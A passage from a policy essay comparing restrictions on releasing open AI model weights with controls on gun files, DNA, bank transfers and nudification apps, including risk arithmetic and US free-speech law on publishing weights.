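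Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take a stronger position in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), calling it "irresponsible" to release the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. They point out that release means losing safeguards and monitoring, and that later improvements may make an open model far more capable than it seemed in testing. They warn that publishing a model with expert knowledge of virology could let unskilled people engineer catastrophic weapons. For other models, they want developers to weigh drawbacks and benefits case by case.

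More recent proposals sort models into tiers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would base each release on demonstrated safety and the risks of its context. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would keep open weights for the two lower tiers but rule them out for the top one, on the grounds that a developer loses control of a model once people have downloaded it.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. No government could shut off Kimi K3 this way, because its weights are public and others can host it. But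 the episode also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about such powers, since a letter from one department cut off many people who had done nothing wrong.

A US limit on release would also miss most of the capable open models, which are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open models of its own. Some US officials have considered banning American companies from using the Chinese models, but that would do little to stop criminals, who can download them anyway.

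In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) also opposes such a ban. He runs Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and would gain if open ones disappeared, and some people had accused the company of wanting that. Amodei replied that it had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". This does not settle what to do about a model that has such capabilities.

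The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes judging a release by its "marginal risk," meaning how much it adds to the risk from models and other technologies that already exist. This test is sensible for a single release, but over several years it could mislead, because each new model might pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total danger kept growing.

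*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) asks which people a restriction would hold back. A foreign intelligence service can probably train or steal a comparable model, but a lone novice may have no alternative. The same may be true of a small hospital that wants to test its own defenses. The paper recommends estimating separately how much a restriction deters casual misuse and how much it hinders legitimate users. It also recommends giving defenders early access until they reach concrete milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems. This approach is more useful than a general rule for or against openness, although a release committee would have to guess many of the probabilities.

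### Harms that need no controlled material

A person may need only a downloaded model and a computer to break into someone else's computer, deceive a bank customer or make a fake sexual image. They don't have to order DNA or chemicals, so regulators have to look for some other point to control.

The main defense against cyberattacks is patching, or fixing the flaws that attackers would exploit. Kapoor and Narayanan are encouraged by the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that people cannot match, and anyone can download them. Yet they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

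After a flaw is found, though, organizations still have to install the fix. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited that May, but many organizations had not installed it, and the attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that hospitals, schools and power grids are still poorly defended. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, a hospital that takes a year to install a patch will be too late.

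A fraudster can use AI to imitate a voice or a face but still needs somewhere to receive the money. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong made 15 transfers totalling about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. Banks can delay an unusual payment, check that the account name matches the intended recipient, and verify the identity of anyone who opens an account. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims tricked into sending money by bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms share the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to check who its account holders are.

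Bank accounts meet several of the conditions for a good chokepoint. Most frauds need an account, and a limited number of licensed companies provide them. Criminals get around these companies' checks by borrowing other people's accounts or asking for cryptocurrency, but those methods add cost and risk.

### The EU's ban on "nudification" apps

An open image model can produce sexual images of a victim from an ordinary photograph without their consent, and the person making them needs neither a bank account nor a flaw in the victim's computer. The European Union has responded by banning AI systems that people use to make such images, and the ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It has applied since December 2, 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The ban came from an amendment to the EU's AI Act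 that took effect in July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The ban is easiest to apply to a company that charges customers to undress people in photographs. The company needs a website, a way to take payments and usually some advertising, so the authorities have several ways to find it. They can fine it, and app stores and payment companies have a good reason to drop it. A company based outside the EU is harder to punish, but it would still lose customers if app stores removed it.

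Someone who runs an open image model at home is much harder to reach. The AI Act's duties for users do not apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, and no company sees what the person makes. Other laws mostly apply once the person shares the image. A 2024 EU directive requires member countries to make it a crime, by June 2027, to publish manipulated intimate images without consent when doing so is likely to cause serious harm. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

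A person who publishes a free model altered for this purpose falls in between. The Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems from its duties, but not from its bans. The publisher might still argue that bare weights are a component, not a complete "system". Even if the authorities won that argument, they could punish a publisher they can identify but could not recall the copies, as is the case for New Jersey with gun files.

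The ban could still prevent a lot of harm, because a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate will usually look for an app and may give up if there isn't an easy one. By early December the ban had applied for only a few days, so there was no evidence yet of how many people it deterred.

### A file for one object, a model for many tasks

A gun file has a fairly obvious purpose, so legislators can describe it in a statute. Defense Distributed argued that New Jersey's law was too vague, but Krause disagreed. The law covers only design files and similar code that someone can use to program a printer to make a gun or gun part, which leaves out the great majority of code. A law against weights that someone "may use" to plan an attack would cover nearly every general-purpose model. Legislators would have to define dangerous models by what they can do, using tests that can miss abilities or go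 out of date when users improve the model.

Restricting a general-purpose model also takes away far more than banning one gun design. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists private use on local computers, adaptation to neglected languages, independent audits and less dependence on a few companies among the benefits of open weights. This favors controls on DNA or bank transfers, which preserve these benefits. But each of those controls addresses only one kind of harm, and nobody can list in advance every harm that a general-purpose model might make easier.

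### A model can help with substitution

The files for the FGC-9 showed builders how to avoid Europe's controls on gun parts, but somebody had to design the gun first, and the files cannot answer a builder's questions. A model can answer questions, so it might adapt a method to the materials someone already has or explain why an attempt failed.

A control that has worked for decades against people with textbooks may work less well against people with a capable AI assistant, because even modest help could matter to someone working alone. If a model raised an attacker's monthly chance of finding an uncontrolled source from 5 to 10 percent, the chance of finding one within a year would rise from 46 to 72 percent. These figures are only illustrative, and a novice may not be able to tell a good suggestion from a plausible mistake.

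Kapoor and Narayanan suggest having trusted experts use AI to look for ways around material controls, so that the authorities can close the gaps. This works only if the authorities can change the controls about as quickly as the models improve, and US chemical security law has given them less power to do so since 2023.

### How many failures are tolerable

If a law on gun parts stopped 90 percent of the people who would otherwise build a gun for a crime, it would be a remarkable success. The remaining guns could still kill people, but each would do limited harm, and police could learn from the failures and improve the law.

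One release of a contagious pathogen could kill far more people than any gun. If 20 people seriously tried to cause an epidemic over a decade, and each had a 10 percent chance of succeeding if nothing stopped them from getting the material, the chance of at least one epidemic would be 88 percent. A control that stopped each of them 90 percent of the time would lower it to 18 percent. That is a large improvement, but almost nobody would accept an 18 percent risk of a catastrophe each decade. Adding an independent defense that stopped half of the remaining attempts would reduce the risk to about 10 percent.

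Real defenses are rarely independent. If one DNA supplier does not screen its orders, all 20 people might find it. The number of serious attempts is also unknown and could be much lower. Still, the example shows why the same evidence can justify different policies. A reduction the size of California's fall in ghost-gun recoveries would be a good result for a gun law but a poor one for a law meant to prevent pandemics.

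This is the best argument for restricting the release of models that would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, because the restriction adds a defense before the material controls apply. It is a much weaker argument for restricting models whose main danger is fraud, since banks and police can tolerate some failures and learn from them.

### Would US law treat published weights as speech?

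Lawyers draw the closest comparisons between weights and gun files, because opponents of limits on the release of either rely on the same cases about computer code. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to the Commerce Department argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

Law professor Alan Rozenshtein disagrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He points out that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas even a skilled engineer cannot understand weights without running the model or analyzing it with a computer. People publish weights mainly so that machines can use them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not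 its weights.

Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. If someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation, the First Amendment would apply, though the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message. A restriction might also violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, but most people use models through a company's servers and don't need the weights.

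The Third Circuit's gun-file ruling mostly supports the same conclusion. Under Krause's test, the publisher must show that the code communicates ideas, but usually only a computer reads weights, to run a model. Krause also compared code with navigation charts, which convey information but which courts have treated more like a product than speech.

A research group could make a better case than Defense Distributed did. It could show that other scientists study the weights to learn how the model works, and that it published them with a paper for that purpose. The First Amendment might then cover the weights, but a court could still uphold a restriction aimed at what the model does, as the Second Circuit did with the DVD program in *Corley*. Krause's opinion also binds federal courts only in the Third Circuit.

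The gun-file petition now before the Supreme Court might not settle whether the First Amendment protects model weights. The question in Defense Distributed (2026) is whether the Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". Even if the Court agreed that it does, a publisher of weights would have to show that they are communicative. *The Open Weight Paradox* treats free-speech protection for code as a real limit on US policy. That is a fair warning about lawsuits, but courts have not agreed that all code is protected.

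The US government has so far had little need to test whether it can rely on chokepoints once weights are public. A January 2025 export rule, which the Trump administration dropped that May, would have required licenses for the weights of some advanced closed models but not for published ones. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of open models "currently outweigh the risks", wording that left room for a different conclusion later.

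Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. When the government licenses speech, US courts generally require clear standards, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. If an AI developer had to wait as long as Defense Distributed did for the State Department's answer, its model would probably be out of date before the government decided.
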